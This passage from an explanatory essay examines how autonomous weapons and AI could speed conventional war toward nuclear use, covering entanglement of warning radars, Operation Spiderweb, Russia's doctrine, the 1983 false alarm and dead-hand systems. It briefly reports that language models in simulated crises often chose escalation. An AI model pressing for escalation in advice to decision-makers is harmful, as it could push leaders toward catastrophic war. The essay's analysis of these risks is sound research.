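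A government may also choose a reply rate above one because the threat of a stronger reply deters attacks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which leaders show toughness during negotiations by tightening their border-defence rules and building them into fleets of drones. One small violation sets off an automatic response, which crosses another boundary and sets off the next, even though each rule may have looked sensible to the government that wrote it.

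### What researchers have simulated

The direct way to test the argument would be to run two countries' weapons software against each other many times under different rules. Armed forces may do something like this in secret, guessing at the enemy's software. The nearest published experiments, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), put language models in charge of imaginary countries. They test how a model chooses between options such as negotiation and attack, but not the split-second reactions of drones and missile batteries. Wargames with automated forces have human players, who take far longer to think than a real exchange would last.

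Other work on this question consists of scenarios. Leys constructs five crises between the United States and an adversary in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, and warns against mistaking such projections for data. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific after a flash war that nobody can fully explain. Neither side in their story has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Though fictional, the story illustrates how software that only advises can also speed up both sides if each commander trusts it and acts at once.

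Scenarios like these can show that a chain of events is possible, but their writers decide how every system reacts. Whether a scenario ends in a runaway war depends on whether its writer assumes reply rates above one. Nobody outside the armed forces knows what the real rates would be, and each armed force knows at most its own.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

A trading program can send another order within a thousandth of a second at almost no cost, but military forces run out of weapons. In the illustration with a reply rate of 1.2, two sides that began with a single missile would have fired about 225 between them by the end of the tenth round trip. An American destroyer has 90 or 96 launch cells, and many of them hold defensive missiles, so a small group of ships could not keep up the exchange much longer than that. Scharre observes that even a malfunctioning autonomous weapon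 stops when its ammunition is gone. Limited ammunition therefore restricts how far a flash war can escalate in its first few minutes, although two hundred missiles could still sink a fleet.

Commanders can also order their forces to hold fire. After the Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the army kept its Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. The order only partly worked, because the battery that later destroyed the American F/A-18 fired as soon as its crew brought it back to readiness. Scharre still credits the human crews with preventing many more such accidents, because they could see that something was wrong and stop.

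However, a drone that keeps fighting when an enemy jams its radio link cannot receive a hold-fire order while it is jammed. The order would still reach the crews who launch the next wave of drones.

Markets also connect all participants through one price. In 2010 every program that traded the E-mini received the same falling price at the same moment, and traders elsewhere used that price to value their own shares. Opposing forces have no such common signal. A destroyer's crew in one strait won't know about a drone attack in another unless somebody tells them, so a local clash should spread less easily than a fall in share prices. But each side is working to connect its own units, which would remove this protection within its forces. Units that share one picture of the battlefield, as Ukraine's do through Delta, could all receive the same false alarm.

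The sceptics' broader objection is that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore the larger process in which armed forces use them. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, makes this argument and judges the feared risks to be low. Planners decide where a weapon may operate, what it may attack and when its crew may switch it on, and they can forbid automatic counter-attacks. This is a strong reason to doubt that fast weapons alone would cause a flash war. But CNA was mainly concerned with civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces. Even if the process works well for each side separately, planners cannot infer from that how the two sides' systems will behave together.

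### When human decisions are the slowest step

Removing people from the decision speeds up a fight only if waiting for them was slowing it down. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and faster software doesn't shorten that flight. A small drone flying at 30 metres per second, though, covers 300 metres in ten seconds. The table compares how long ten rounds of attack and counterattack (20 attacks) take with and without a person who spends one minute approving each attack. The times are illustrative, and the cyber row assumes that each attack takes one second.

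| Type of exchange | Machines decide at once | A person takes a minute each time | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruise missiles across 100 km | 1 h 51 min | 2 h 11 min | 1.2 times |
| Small drones across 300 m | 3 min 20 s | 23 min 20 s | 7 times |
| Automated cyberattacks | 20 s | 20 min 20 s | 61 times |

Human approval adds little time to the missile exchange but takes up most of the time in the other two. Runaway escalation is therefore most plausible where attacks arrive almost as soon as someone decides on them.

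Automated cyber operations could escalate quickly, but only within limits. A program can answer an intrusion in well under a second, but breaking into a well-defended network usually takes weeks or months of preparation. Two automated systems could quickly use up the access they already had, and would then have to slow down while they gained more.

Close-range drones could also create this kind of feedback loop, and they are already in use. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that were completely beyond their operators' control. Their software had learned to look for fuel canisters. One drone went off course near a petrol station and exploded close to three people running for shelter, killing them all. These drones may not count as fully autonomous weapons, which CSIS says nobody has fielded, but they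 did not need an operator for the final attack. The attack could not start a feedback loop because Ukraine had no swarm nearby with orders to strike back automatically. A loop may become possible once both armies have such drones within a few hundred metres of each other.

Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and high-power microwaves, reach their targets at the speed of light. A laser usually has to stay on one spot for several seconds to burn through it, but that is still less time than a person needs to make a careful decision. Satellites may be the most worrying targets, because a laser can blind a sensor without leaving debris, and the victim may not know at first whether the cause was an attack or a fault.

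Long flight times protect people only if the software doesn't fire back immediately. A system that responds when it detects a launch can send its own missiles within seconds, and both sides may have fired everything while the first missile is still in the air. Planners can avoid this by letting automatic systems shoot down incoming missiles and leaving the counter-attack to people, who can then use the five and a half minutes to check whether the missile is real and where it is going.

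### The pressure to remove human delay

Governments that understand these risks may still automate, because they fear a rival that does. In May 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators", like the robots in the films, that made worse decisions but made them faster (quoted in Scharre, 2018, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*). Two months earlier, Altmann and Sauer report, Work had said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only in fields where events move faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He conceded, though, that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

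Two careful governments could each have good reason to automate their forces and both end up worse off. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a battle if both keep people in the loop. If one side automates alone, its chance rises to 70 per cent, and if both automate, the chances return to 50. Automating therefore raises a side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points whatever its rival does. Suppose also that each automated force carries a 5 per cent risk of starting an accidental war, and that such a war is twice as bad as losing the battle. The added risk then offsets only 10 of the 20 points, so each side still does better by automating. Once both have automated, neither has an advantage, and both face a new risk of accidental war of nearly 10 per cent.

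The result changes if the accident is bad enough. If an accidental war is ten times as bad as losing the battle, the 5 per cent risk amounts to an expected loss of 50 points against a gain of 20, and a government that sees this will keep people in the loop even if its rival does not. Nuclear-armed states should be in this position when they face each other, but they may not see it, because their armed forces can measure the advantage of speed in every exercise but can only guess at the risk of an accidental war.

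The pressure also varies with the weapon. On the figures above, a navy exchanging missiles at long range gains about a fifth by removing a one-minute check. It has little reason to take the risk, but a drone unit at close range may lose everything in that minute. If governments follow their interests, automation should advance fastest in the kinds of combat most prone to runaway escalation.

Armed forces have other reasons to hold back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which presents the case on both sides, notes that militaries want reliable systems and that leaders do not want to limit their own options in a crisis. Scharre reports a strong belief in the US military that people should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it. He expects it to take several decades for fighting across a whole front to outpace human control, if it ever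 does. The jump in the Pentagon's budget request for autonomous warfare makes an earlier date seem more plausible. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to adopt AI for a "decision advantage" in a crisis or war.

Scharre noted in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that some Chinese military scholars have written of a coming "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. American officials read such phrases as a sign that China may automate, and Chinese officials can read Work's remarks the same way. If each side expects the other to automate first, that is enough to drive a race. Nobody can order two armed forces at war to slow down together, as regulators can pause all trading in a market. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on warfare was appealing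 but that he did not know how to make one work.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous systems could make a country fear a quick defeat, but adds that they might also give its leaders more time. If a commander has five minutes to decide and analysts take four to compare radar, satellite and acoustic data, only one minute is left to think. Software that compares the data in one minute leaves four. But an armed force that fears its rival's speed may use the three minutes saved to fire sooner.

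## How would a fast conventional fight reach nuclear weapons?

A conventional flash war between drones and missile batteries would turn nuclear only if the people who control nuclear weapons decided to use them. Fast fighting could push them towards that decision by destroying radars and satellites that also serve the nuclear forces, or by threatening the launchers, submarines and bombers that a state needs for retaliation. Fear of losing within hours could also lead a government to loosen its control over nuclear weapons before any fighting starts.

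### Radars and satellites that serve two purposes

The political scientist Barry Posen described the danger of entanglement in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He warned that a state whose nuclear forces came under heavy conventional attack might respond with nuclear weapons, on any scale from a single demonstration shot to a full strike on the enemy's arsenal. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later focused on the equipment that warns of attacks and carries orders. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he pointed out that conventional weapons can increasingly reach this equipment far from the battlefield, including in orbit.

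The attacker would usually have an ordinary military purpose, such as getting bombers past an air defence network by destroying its radars and cutting its communications. If that equipment also serves the nuclear forces, the strike weakens nuclear command and control whether or not the attacker intended it. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls this an "incidental attack" and gives several reasons to expect more of them. Weapons have become more precise, the United States gave up backup systems after the Cold War to save money, and American, Chinese and Russian war plans all include attacks on an enemy's command systems.

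New conventional weapons add to the list of targets. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and until recently Russia's were of little use in a conventional war. Hypersonic gliders are largely invisible to the big warning radars, so satellites are probably the best way to detect their launch. Acton argues that once the United States has conventional gliders, it will also have a reason to blind Russia's satellites in a conventional war.

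A state whose nuclear weapons are threatened by an attack might fire them while it can, for fear of losing them. It might also mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". If it detects a cyber intrusion, it might mistake spying for sabotage.

Acton's "damage-limitation window" applies to the United States, which openly plans to destroy enemy nuclear missiles before launch if a nuclear war seems unavoidable. That plan depends on sensors and communications. If American leaders see these under attack, they may fear that it will be too late to carry out the plan once the war turns nuclear. In a later preface, Acton added that the plan would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but that leaders might not fully understand this and might be reluctant to give the plan up.

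### Attacks on warning radars in 2024 and 2026

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian radar sites built to detect an incoming nuclear strike. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that the drones damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. Satellite images of the second site, at Orsk near Kazakhstan, showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar. Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles.

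The attacks gained Ukraine little militarily. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, calculated that the Armavir radar could cover only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, and that Orsk was too far away to help Russia. Many officials in Moscow believed that Washington directed Ukraine's targeting, and Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated publicly that the Americans had known of the attacks or even ordered them. The US government privately told Ukraine that it was worried.

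Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time allowed it to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear command and control. Acton advised taking that threat "seriously rather than literally". Nuclear use would have been grossly disproportionate, but Russia might have raised the alert level of its forces to deter further attacks. A Russian deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical response", but no nuclear response followed.

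Iran attacked the same kind of equipment in 2026. On the first day of the war it damaged the AN/FPS-132, a very large early-warning radar in Qatar. Satellite images cited in TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* confirmed the damage. AP's *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026) analysed strikes on more than two dozen bases and found that Iran concentrated on early-warning systems before moving on to aircraft and buildings. By late March Iran was launching over 90 per cent fewer missiles and drones than at the start, but it still aimed at radars, satellite terminals and tanker aircraft, according to Scanlon's *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026). Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Scanlon that the pattern suggested deliberate doctrine.

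Donald Trump's first administration warned that it might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its warning systems. His second administration did not use them when Iran hit the radar in Qatar. But neither Iran nor Ukraine has nuclear weapons, so neither could have followed its attack with a nuclear strike. The two cases are strong evidence that armed forces will attack warning radars in a conventional war, but much weaker evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react if another nuclear-armed state attacked its radars.

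### What a target recogniser cannot know

Autonomous weapons would make incidental attacks more likely because the software that recognises a target cannot detect what else the target does. Automatic target recognition compares an object's shape, heat or radio signals with examples from its training. A developer can train it to recognise the launcher of a Chinese DF-26 missile, but the DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the software may identify every launcher correctly without any information about the warheads. Acton warned in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that American forces hunting conventional DF-26s might destroy nuclear ones by mistake, which China would see as extremely escalatory.

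The risk of hitting a nuclear missile rises quickly with the number of launchers destroyed. If one launcher in ten carries a nuclear warhead and looks the same as the others, a swarm that destroys ten launchers has a 65 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear missile, and a swarm that destroys thirty has a 96 per cent chance.

A human analyst cannot look inside the missile either, but may know which brigade operates it or notice unusual guards around it. The analyst can also ask a superior whether the target is worth the risk. Engineers could give the software some of this intelligence, but they would find it hard to keep it up to date while the weapon is searching by itself behind enemy lines.

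Fixed sites are easier to protect. Planners can put the coordinates of a warning radar on a no-strike list, and software will probably follow the list more reliably than a tired officer would. But planners must first know that a site has a nuclear role. In the example of the two navies, the shore command post that directed the drones also relayed messages to missile submarines, and an enemy might not know that.

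Speed also affects how an attack looks to the victim. If people approve each strike, destroying ten radars and relay stations may take several days, which gives the attacker time to explain that it is fighting a conventional war. An automated force might destroy all ten within an hour. Generals who lose many sensors at once have more reason to fear a nuclear attack, because one might well begin that way.

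### The objection to entanglement

Kroenig and Massa (2021), of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, reject most of this reasoning. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, they argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma. A leader who fears losing the country's nuclear weapons can also negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or disperse mobile missiles. Firing first at an enemy with a secure second strike would bring on the attack the leader wanted to avoid.

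They also cite historical cases. Soviet fighters fought and sometimes shot down American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union never mistook such flights for the start of a nuclear war. In 1991 the United States wrecked Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons. In 1999 India bombed Pakistani forces with Mirage 2000 jets, which also have a nuclear role, and that war stayed conventional.

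Kroenig and Massa even see benefits in entanglement. If a state has hundreds of missiles that might carry nuclear warheads, an enemy would have to destroy many more targets in a disarming strike. An enemy that believes attacks on dual-use equipment could lead to nuclear escalation may also leave that equipment alone.

Kroenig and Massa's argument makes it hard to believe that a leader would launch nuclear weapons simply because an enemy had hit a radar. Their historical evidence is less reassuring, because most of their cases involve aircraft that might have carried nuclear weapons rather than the blinding of a nuclear-armed state. They acknowledge that they have no comparable case of blinding, and that nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war against each other.

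They also accept as plausible a narrower danger that Posen described, that a threatened state may put its nuclear forces on alert or delegate launch authority, making an accident more likely. They list nuclear alerts among a leader's options short of nuclear use, and Acton named a higher alert level as one possible Russian reaction to the radar strikes. Both sides therefore think a threatened state might raise its alert level, and they disagree mainly about how dangerous that would be.

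### Tracking launchers and submarines

Mobile missiles and submarines survive by hiding, and AI might help an enemy find them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones could watch for missile trucks while software combined their pictures with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report submarines passing through. Task Force Ocean, a project run by the US Navy's research office, sought to use machine learning to outperform people at tracking.

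A launcher that has been found can still drive away before a weapon arrives. If it travels at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour, it could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the strike takes ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometres, still far too large for a conventional warhead to cover. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but an attacker would need to track the launcher until impact.

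The attacker would also have to do this for every launcher at once, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. The table shows the chance of destroying all of them, assuming for simplicity that destroying one launcher does not affect the chance of destroying another.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 20 launchers | All of 100 launchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
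| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would probably still suffer retaliation from a state with 100 launchers. Against 20 launchers, the attacker would have roughly a four in five chance of escaping retaliation, which helps explain why states with small arsenals have more to fear from better tracking. The success rate would be lower if the defender used decoys or shot down the drones.

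Submarines are harder to find. Underwater drones are small and have little power, and they can't easily send what they detect through seawater. An attacker would need a huge number of sensors to monitor even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known bottlenecks. Better AI would not be enough without better batteries and smaller electronics. SIPRI researchers Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large arsenals to stay fairly secure, citing a 2025 article by the political scientist Charles Glaser, and these obstacles support that view.

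Governments may still worry, since they cannot measure how well an enemy tracks their forces and tend to prepare for the worst. Chernavskikh and Palayer think concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. More launchers make a disarming strike harder, as the table shows, so the build-up may reduce China's fear of a surprise attack while increasing other countries' fear of one.

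### Operation Spiderweb

Bombers on an airfield are much easier targets than trucks or submarines, as Ukraine demonstrated on 1 June 2025 when it raided Russian bomber bases with small first-person-view drones. The Security Service of Ukraine, which ran the operation, says in *June 1, 2025* that it spent more than a year and a half preparing and used 117 drones. The drones struck four airfields: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the Arctic, and Ivanovo and Dyagilevo in western Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a strike on a fifth base, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way there.

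In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, the Security Service of Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, most of them beyond repair. It later described all 41 as destroyed and put the damage at more than $7 billion.

Independent counts are much lower. Tochnyi, a group that analyses public footage and satellite images, confirmed that Russia lost seven Tu-95 and four Tu-22M3 bombers. It could not determine what 76 of the 117 drones had hit, so the true figure may be higher. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. The widely repeated claim that Ukraine damaged a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers depends on the Ukrainian count, and the eleven confirmed losses are roughly a tenth of those bombers.

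The role of AI is even less certain. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reports the security service's claim that drones which lost their signal continued along pre-programmed routes with the help of AI and set off their warheads automatically at the target. This is consistent with what other Ukrainian drones can do, but the service is the only source for it. Film of an explosion can't show whether a pilot or a program flew the last few metres. It is clear, however, that people chose the bases and the type of aircraft long beforehand and that pilots controlled at least some of the drones through Russia's mobile phone network.

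Russia responded with conventional weapons. Its negotiators met Ukraine's in Istanbul the next day, as planned. On the night of 5 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine, which its defence ministry called a reply to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had attacked Ukrainian cities on a similar scale before, so it is hard to say how much of the barrage was retaliation.

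Russia could show restraint because its submarines and land-based missiles were untouched and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up. A country that kept most of its nuclear weapons on aircraft at a few bases would be in far more danger if a nuclear-armed state attacked it this way. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) calls the use of cheap drones deep inside Russia a blueprint for modern warfare. Full autonomy would make such an attack easier to scale up, because the attacker would no longer need a pilot and a working phone signal for each drone. It could then strike every base at once with thousands of drones.

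### Drones in Russia's nuclear doctrine

Vladimir Putin approved a revised Russian nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, a little over six months before Spiderweb. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that it puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as a reason for nuclear use and explicitly includes drones. Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that an enemy has launched aircraft, missiles or drones on a massive scale and that they are crossing Russia's border. The 2020 doctrine named only ballistic missiles in this context.

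The clause permits Russia to use nuclear weapons but does not require it to. It does not specify how many drones count as massive, and the decision remains with the president. The vagueness is probably deliberate, since an enemy that doesn't know the limit may stay further away from it.

Taken literally, the clause did not cover Spiderweb, because the drones took off inside Russia and never crossed the border in flight. A separate clause that fits better allows nuclear use after attacks on important state or military sites if their loss would disrupt a nuclear response, and Russia could have argued that bomber bases qualify. Ukraine has also sent more than 300 drones across the border in a single night, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response.

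Russia's behaviour so far suggests that the doctrine is mainly a threat meant to deter NATO. Its wording still matters for fast weapons because its condition is a launch and a border crossing, both of which happen before anyone knows what the weapons will hit. The same clause covers propeller drones, which take hours to reach Moscow and leave plenty of time to find out, and hypersonic missiles, which do not.

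### How long a leader has to decide

A government that expects to lose a war within hours may prepare its nuclear forces to act faster. It could adopt launch on warning or pre-delegate the authority to fire. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists both among the ways states may respond to new threats to their nuclear forces. Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering launch under attack, perhaps only during a crisis, and was building the technology for it.

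AI Frontiers gives decision times of 15 to 30 minutes traditionally and under ten for hypersonic weapons, but these depend heavily on where the missile starts and which sensor detects it first. The table uses rough flight times and assumes that officers need five minutes to check a warning and another five to send an order and launch.

| Incoming missile | Minutes from detection to impact | Minutes left to decide |
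|---|---:|---:|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 30 | 20 |
| Submarine-launched missile from 2,000 km | 12 | 2 |
| Intercontinental glider, if a satellite detects the launch | 30 | 20 |
| The same glider, if only a radar detects it | 5 | 0 |

The last figure follows from the curve of the earth, which hides a glider 45 kilometres up from ground radar until it is about 870 kilometres away. At three kilometres a second, it then arrives in just under five minutes. A country with working early-warning satellites would know of the launch about 25 minutes before its radar detected the glider, although it might not know where the glider was heading. Hypersonic weapons are therefore most dangerous to a country that has few such satellites or has just lost them. An attacker who blinds a satellite to gain an advantage in a conventional fight could cut a leader's time to decide from 20 minutes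 to zero.

Submarines have posed nearly as severe a problem since the late 1960s, when Soviet boats began to patrol within range of American cities. The United States relied on its own submarines rather than on launching faster, so a president does not have to decide within two minutes. Countries without a reliable submarine force are under more pressure to decide quickly.

Short deadlines also lead to worse decisions. People in a hurry tend to follow their first impression, and AI Frontiers describes how leaders fix on the earliest proposals. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous options that American officials considered came up in the first days, and the officials had time to discard them.

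Faster conventional fighting may not change nuclear postures much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that leaders have little time. A quick defeat on the battlefield also doesn't by itself remove the ability to retaliate. The same essay predicts that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with automation, while vulnerable states, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted to take them.

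### What remains of a president's choice

Sceptics reply more broadly that somebody still has to choose nuclear war. Leaders guard that decision closely, and a president with only a few minutes to decide can still choose to wait. Kroenig and Massa add that a threatened state often could not launch in time. A bomber detected 100 kilometres away and flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour arrives in six minutes. In that time, officials would have to identify it, reach the president, get a decision and transmit the order. Once the bomber had dropped conventional bombs or turned away, they could call off any nuclear response.

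This reply works well against the idea that a strike on a radar or a bomber base would lead directly to a nuclear launch, since Russia absorbed both in 2024 and 2025 without launching nuclear weapons. It is weaker if a false alarm follows the strike. In 1983 Soviet ground radars never confirmed the missiles that the satellite system had reported, which supported Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. If a conventional attack had already destroyed those radars, the lack of confirmation would not have supported his judgement. A president in that position would still have a choice, but much less information.

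Threats to second-strike forces are unlikely to cause nuclear war between the largest nuclear powers, because enough submarines would survive for a president to wait. The danger is greater for a state with twenty launchers and an enemy that might find them all. Firing first would probably still be suicidal, so such a state is more likely to disperse its weapons, put them on alert or give field commanders more authority over them.

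Time pressure is the hardest of these dangers to dismiss, because a government can arrange in advance for a launch that doesn't wait for the president's decision. Kroenig and Massa concede that automated responses or pre-delegation could make it physically possible to launch within six minutes. They wrote in 2021 that no nuclear-armed state had such a plan, but in 2022 North Korea adopted a law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system. If officers in the field already have authority to fire nuclear weapons, a drone strike that cuts their link to the capital may leave the decision to them.

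## Would a nuclear-armed state automate its launch decision?

A government that fears losing contact with its officers could go beyond pre-delegation and let a machine order a launch. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s, without AI, and two American strategists have argued for a modern version. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and none has announced that it will let AI launch them. AI is more likely to affect a launch through the warnings and advice that leaders receive.

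### Warning, advice and authority to launch

Early-warning software helps judge whether signals from satellites and radars amount to an attack, and computers have done part of this work since the 1960s. AI might recognise a launch sooner, but there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz notes that developers would have to use simulated data and that an enemy might learn to fool the software. He also worries that a government that trusted the software completely might cut the number of officers on watch.

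Some American systems try to predict missile launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes how AI is entering this pre-launch, or "left of launch", work, which includes finding ways to stop a missile on the ground by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. A false prediction is hard to detect because radar cannot check it before a missile takes off. Such an error could lead a president to order a conventional attack on another state's nuclear forces, even though the AI has no authority to launch anything.

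An AI adviser would summarise the situation and propose responses, but the president would still choose. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, warns that commanders under pressure may get machine-generated lists of options that leave out more creative ways to end a crisis. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), adds that the world has had too few nuclear crises to train a specialised system. Developers therefore turn to general language models, which have often escalated in simulated crises. The report also cites a Chinese scholar, Lu Chuanying, who expects officials in an emergency to doubt a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

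A machine has authority to launch if it can send the order without a person approving it at the time. Automating only the transmission of the order is a lesser step. In the American Cold War system, for example, a person had to activate the launch message before machines delivered it to distant commanders.

A president can keep the formal authority to launch and still lose much of the real choice. With two minutes to decide, one recommended response and no time to look at the data, a president has little basis for rejecting the recommendation.

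### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow when Oko, a new satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad.

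Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. He later said that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not trust the new system. He also admitted that he had been far from sure. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle and a satellite registered it as rocket flames.

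Horowitz may overstate the danger in writing that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, since Petrov controlled no missiles. His superiors would have had to persuade the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to fire while the ground radars still showed nothing, and nobody knows what they would have done.

Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm came from outside the sensor data. He knew that a nuclear war would probably start with a large attack. Programmers could give software a similar rule, such as ignoring any attack by fewer than 50 missiles, but an enemy who found out could try to kill the Soviet leadership with 49. Machine learning would not have prevented the false alarm either, unless somebody had thought of the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused it and included it in the simulated training data.

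The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. The table shows results for a hypothetical system that detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks.

| Situation | Chance of a real attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Conventional war, sensors intact | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
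| Conventional war, sensors damaged or jammed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

In peacetime, the warning system gives a false alarm only about once in 27 years, but real attacks are so rare that 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Leaders have good reason to believe the same alarm during a conventional war, when a real attack is more likely. But if the fighting has damaged the radars and satellites, false alarms become more common and the alarm is probably false. Software still calibrated for intact sensors would put the chance of a real attack at 91 per cent when the correct figure was 9 per cent. An officer could make the same mistake, but could also telephone the radar station to check whether it was still working.

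### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders wanted their forces to retaliate even if an American attack killed everyone with the authority to order it, so they had a system called Perimeter built, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. By most accounts, it entered service around 1985.

The Soviet leadership would have switched Perimeter on in a crisis. Its sensors would then have monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, tremors and radiation. If the system detected an attack, it would have tried to contact the General Staff in Moscow. If nobody answered, authority to launch would have passed to officers much further down the chain of command. Special rockets would have flown across the country, broadcasting the launch order by radio to whatever nuclear forces had survived.

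Accounts disagree about how much those officers had to do. In Horowitz's account, the system passes authority to local commanders and fires the rockets that carry the order. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a lower-level official who operates the system and receives the authority from it. If that official could decide not to fire the rockets, a human still made the final choice, though with almost no information and strong reason to think the country had been destroyed.

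Specialists also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, but an official in his position would have reason to say so even if it were untrue.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made false alarms less dangerous. A leader who doubted a warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that it would retaliate if the missiles were real. This is a serious argument, because being able to wait relieves the time pressure that makes launch on warning so risky. But it applies only to a system that waits for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to detect falsely than missile launches. In 1983, satellites mistook glints of sunlight for missiles, and a machine that launched on satellite evidence alone would have started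 a war.

### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, proposed an AI-based nuclear retaliation system for the United States in 2019 and defended the idea again in 2024. They feared that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could destroy the government before a president had time to receive the warning, choose a response and send the order. Their system would detect the attack and direct the nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. They argued that an enemy that knew retaliation was certain would have no reason to attempt a surprise attack on Washington.

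The concern about time is reasonable, but a president can wait as long as American submarines survive. The United States needs somebody alive with the authority to give them orders, and it already has a line of presidential successors and command posts on aircraft. In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays in a safe on board, where a person would open it after such an attack.

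An American dead hand that fired before the enemy's missiles landed would depend on warning sensors, so it would lack Perimeter's main safety feature, which is that it waits for nuclear explosions. An American system that also waited would be safer but would add less to what the submarines already provide.

### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a state that automates its launch decision to coerce other states. Nuclear threats are usually poor tools of blackmail. Carrying one out would be suicidal if both sides have a secure second strike, and there is a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small piece of territory is therefore probably bluffing. Automation could make the threat more believable because the leader would no longer have to decide to carry it out.

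Researchers tested this idea on British members of parliament and members of the public. The participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO ally, and threatened a nuclear attack on countries such as the United Kingdom if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

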